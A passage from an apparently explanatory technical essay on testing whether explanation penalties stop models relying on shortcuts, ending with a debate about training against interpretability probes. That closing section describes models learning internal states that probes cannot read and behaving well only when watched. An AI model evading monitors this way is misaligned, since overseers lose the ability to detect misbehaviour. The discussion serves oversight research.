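Since both penalties act on input gradients, their weak effect can come from a narrow explanation but not from a stale reference.

The drops in performance on pictures where the shortcut still matched the label are no reason to reject a model, because using the shortcut helps on those pictures.

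If the developer can add the shortcut to a picture, counting how often this changes the prediction gives a more direct measure. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) adds a small patch to each of 9,000 test pictures and reports that the prediction changed in 33.5% of cases for a network that had learned the shortcut and 1.2% for one that had not. This count needs no labels, and it includes cases where the patch turns one wrong answer into another, which accuracy misses.

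Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the annotations. Ying and colleagues describe earlier work on answering questions about pictures in which the gains persisted when random annotations replaced the human ones, apparently because the extra loss acted as a general form of regularisation. The developer can check for this by training another model with random masks. When Ying and colleagues did so, the improvement from their own method disappeared.

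### The object alone and the shortcut alone

If accuracy is still poor with a random shortcut, the model may be using the shortcut, or it may have become bad at recognising the object. Showing each kind of evidence separately distinguishes the two. Dembinsky and colleagues summarise the results as a foreground preference:

Φ = accuracy on object-only pictures − accuracy on shortcut-only pictures

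In the shortcut-only pictures, the shortcut always matches the label, so a network that relies on it completely can score 100%. One that ignores it should score about 10%. A network that scores 40% with the object and 90% with the shortcut has Φ = −50 points.

The unguided ResNet18 did better with the coloured square alone than with the object alone at all three correlation strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it did better with the shortcut alone only when the correlation was high. Sufficiency most reliably made the networks depend more on the object, again mainly for squares and backgrounds. The two explanation penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

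However, the object-only test slightly favors Sufficiency, because that objective trains the network on the same type of picture, an object on a plain background. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. The test with a random shortcut doesn't have this problem, and Sufficiency did better there too.

Φ can also rise because the network got worse at everything, so the developer should check both accuracies. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) studies methods that suppress features whose relation to the label varies between data sources. These methods improved performance on new data only when they left the stable feature intact. With 256 examples per source, the stable feature was damaged at weaker settings than with 8,192, so the risk is greater with small datasets.

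These tests also cannot replace the test with a random shortcut. Using ordinary test data, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy on the important parts of a picture alone, confidence on the unimportant parts alone, and how stable the answers were when the unimportant parts changed. Adding these measurements to ordinary accuracy did not improve predictions of accuracy on data with a different distribution.

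### Attributions that training did not use

A penalised attribution should look good after training, so it is weak evidence that the penalty worked. The developer needs to compute other attributions, preferably with methods that work differently. In the text classifiers discussed earlier, for example, only a method that traces the whole network showed how little the attention penalty had changed.

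Dembinsky and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Three use gradients, as the penalties do, and the other three (occlusion, LIME and SHAP) hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. The penalties raised the share of attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average. The gains were clearest for the gradient methods and much weaker for the other three. Sufficiency, which changed behaviour most, improved the maps only modestly.

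They also measured how faithful the maps were, which they call fidelity. They replaced pixels with the average colour, 5% at a time, once starting from the highest-ranked pixels and once from the lowest-ranked. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after step i of the first run, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for the second run, and n is the number of steps. With a good map, the answer changes early in the first run and late in the second. With twenty steps, the weight falls from 1 at the first step to 0.17 at the tenth, so the early steps count most.

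When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved foreground preference and accuracy with a random shortcut, but fidelity fell for all six methods. When the coloured square matched the label 95% of the time, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, foreground preference and the maps, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanations towards the object more than it shifted the model.

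For the square, there may be a simpler reason. Deleting the top-ranked 5% of the pixels can be enough to change a network's answer if it relies on a small square, but if it relies on a whole coat, the answer may stay the same for several steps even when the ranking is perfect. Because early steps count most, the score can fall when a network switches from the square to the coat. High fidelity also doesn't show that a network's reasons are good, since a map that correctly highlights the square is faithful even when the network is relying on a shortcut.

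### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found that good saliency maps and good generalisation don't always go together on medical images. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospitals. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital, and in the test data, 90% came from the other. Another task was to detect pneumonia, where the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

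They compared ordinary training with several methods that use a mask of the relevant region. One shuffles all the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff penalises the difference between a layer's activations for the full picture and for the shuffled one. GradMask and the method from Ross and colleagues both penalise input gradients outside the mask. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area the two cover together. The numbers are averages over ten runs.

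| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff generalised best, although its maps overlapped the mask slightly less than those from ordinary training. GradMask had the best maps, which on their own would have suggested a complete success, but it performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. The ordinary network scored 0.20, ranking most healthy patients above sick ones because the shortcut was reversed. GradMask therefore seems to have removed most of the shortcut's net effect without getting the network to recognise pneumonia.

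The heart results are less clear because the AUROC for shuffled backgrounds had a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs. Viviano and colleagues also warn that they used small datasets with unusually large shifts. They suggest that the mismatch may arise because a convolutional network can learn a filter from inside the mask that also responds to similar patterns outside it. The mask can also contain misleading features.

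On an artificial dataset, where the task was to tell one cross from two, networks with better maps did generalise better. A developer who validates a method only on a toy problem could therefore trust the maps too much. A finding by Ying and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. Their models predicted more accurately when the explanation both matched the human annotation and was faithful, but not when it only matched.

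### A freshly fitted probe

If the behavioural tests fail, the developer can check whether the reference is stale by refitting it on the finished model and recomputing the explanation loss without further training. A jump in the loss means the old reference was stale.

Even a detector that learns throughout training can miss information that remains in the model. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained a text model to hide a demographic attribute from a classifier that was learning to detect it at the same time. After 50 epochs, that classifier was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture and training data then reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same kind of leftover information with a simple linear classifier.

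Even a new probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026), probes could read the digit from the hidden features with 97.0 to 98.8% accuracy for every training method. Yet the methods performed very differently when the shortcut was reversed, and spreading the shortcut over 196 coordinates instead of four changed the gap between two of them by 52.8 points. Most of the change was in how the output layer weighted the features.

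The developer should fit new probes at several layers, because a single probe near the output could miss where the shortcut enters. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers contributed more to encoding the shortcut, while later layers contributed more to losing the features the task needs.

### After the penalty ends

All these results apply to one checkpoint. If anyone plans to train the model further, the developer should continue training without the penalty on similar data and repeat the tests at intervals.

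*Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) did this with language models after removing social biases. It measured bias every 500 steps for up to 5,500 steps of fine-tuning, and the scores rose on every task, even for models that had looked unbiased at the start. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) similarly trained a model on one task with a bias penalty and then on another without it. According to *Debiasing isn't enough!*, that line of work concluded the opposite, that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected. A developer can't assume either outcome and has to run the test on the data it will use for later training.

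The developer should compare each later checkpoint's attribution map with the original annotation, because a map that hasn't changed since the last checkpoint may have been wrong both times. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) points out the same problem in methods that store a model's own attribution maps and penalise later departures from them. If the model already relied on the background when it produced the stored map, the penalty preserves that mistake.

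### Reading the results together

An invented example shows how the tests combine. Suppose a network is right 85% of the time when it uses the object, and the shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. Without a penalty, the network follows the shortcut on 60% of pictures and the object on the other 40%. If the evidence it follows is missing, it guesses among ten classes. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91% on pictures like the training ones, and 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 85% = 40% when the shortcut is random.

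The developer penalises sensitivity to a shortcut direction at one place in the network, and the explanation loss falls from 1 to 0.01. The last four columns give possible outcomes.

| Test | No penalty | Success | Stale reference | Narrow explanation | Object damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation loss, old direction | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, shortcut as in training | 91% | 85% | 91% | 91% | 35% |
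| Accuracy, random shortcut | 40% | 85% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy, object only | 40% | 85% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy, shortcut only | 64% | 10% | 64% | 64% | 10% |
| Foreground preference Φ | −24 | +75 | −24 | −24 | +25 |
| Share of a whole-network attribution on the shortcut | 60% | 5% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Accuracy of a new probe for the shortcut | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Explanation loss, new direction | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

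The explanation loss that the developer watched during training is the same in all four outcomes, but accuracy with a random shortcut identifies the successful one. In the last column, Φ has risen by 49 points and the attribution looks excellent, but the network is worse than before. A mask that covers part of the object or a λ that is far too large could cause this.

Recomputing the loss with a new direction can separate a stale reference from a narrow explanation. Behavioural tests can't, because the network behaves identically in both cases. If the old direction went stale, the loss rises to 0.95, and the developer can try training again with regular refits. The loss stays at 0.01 if the direction is current but the shortcut reaches the output by another route, or if the slope is zero only for small changes. Refitting won't help then, and the developer needs an explanation that covers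 more of the network or larger changes to the input.

The new probe's accuracy is the same in every column, so it can't be used to identify the success. Real results will be messier, and a run can have both a stale reference and a narrow explanation. In that case, the loss with a new direction will be high, and fixing the reference will only partly improve the behavioural test results.

### Whether to train on internal signals at all

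The test with a new direction assumes that a new probe can still find the concept after training. Some researchers think that developers should never train on a model's internals because doing so puts this ability at risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2025, calling such training "the most forbidden technique". Developers use interpretability tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. If they also train on what the tools detect, they reward the model for internal states that the tools can't read, and they can no longer tell when it is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had put the point more briefly in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz concludes that training should use only the model's final output.

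Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Researchers accept this for a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why using internals must be worse. Whether it is worse depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Internals may also be the easiest way to specify some goals, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons rather than behave well only because it can tell it is being watched.

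I think a commenter on Nanda's post gives the strongest answer to this. When developers train on outputs, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check its internals. If they also train on the internals, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools. Training against linear probes may break those probes while non-linear ones, or probes for other concepts, keep working. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check.

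They disagree less about particular methods than about the general rule. Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit regularly during training than about frozen ones, because refitting may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. But Nanda concedes that refitting also makes the penalty more effective. The results on refitted probes discussed earlier are mildly reassuring, since new probes still detected harmful answers after training almost as well as in the original model. However, those runs lasted only 50 steps, and Nanda is concerned about much longer training.

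Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about ordinary training of language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends only a particular design, loosely based on the brain. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In the design, an interpretability tool reads the beliefs and its output affects the reward, but the reward changes only the desires, so no gradient pushes the beliefs to become unreadable.

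RR-ClArC has a similar structure, in which the frozen lower layers correspond to the beliefs. Neither design gives full protection, because the upper layers in RR-ClArC can still use other directions, and Byrnes admits in a footnote that the reward will still make a plan that escapes detection more common if one arises by chance.

The dispute matters less for a given explanation penalty when the developer has a behavioural test. For the grey patch on the digits, anyone can randomise the patch and count the errors, and that check would stay reliable even if the penalty ruined every probe. It is harder to test whether a model behaves well only when watched, because testing the model is a way of watching it. Mowshowitz's argument and Nanda's reason for wanting to use internals are both strongest in that case.

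*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) gives a practical rule that both sides could accept, which is to hold out some measures that are not correlated with the ones used in training. Two measures can be correlated because training against one degrades the other, or because both miss the same cases. A second linear probe fitted to the same examples at the same layer is therefore a poor held-out measure. Probes fitted to different data at other layers are better, and a behavioural test is better still.

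The rule also applies to choosing between finished models. A developer who trains with twenty values of λ and keeps the model with the best accuracy under a random shortcut has used that test for selection, so its result is no longer an independent check. The final test should use different pictures, ideally with a different form of shortcut, and the developer should run it only once.
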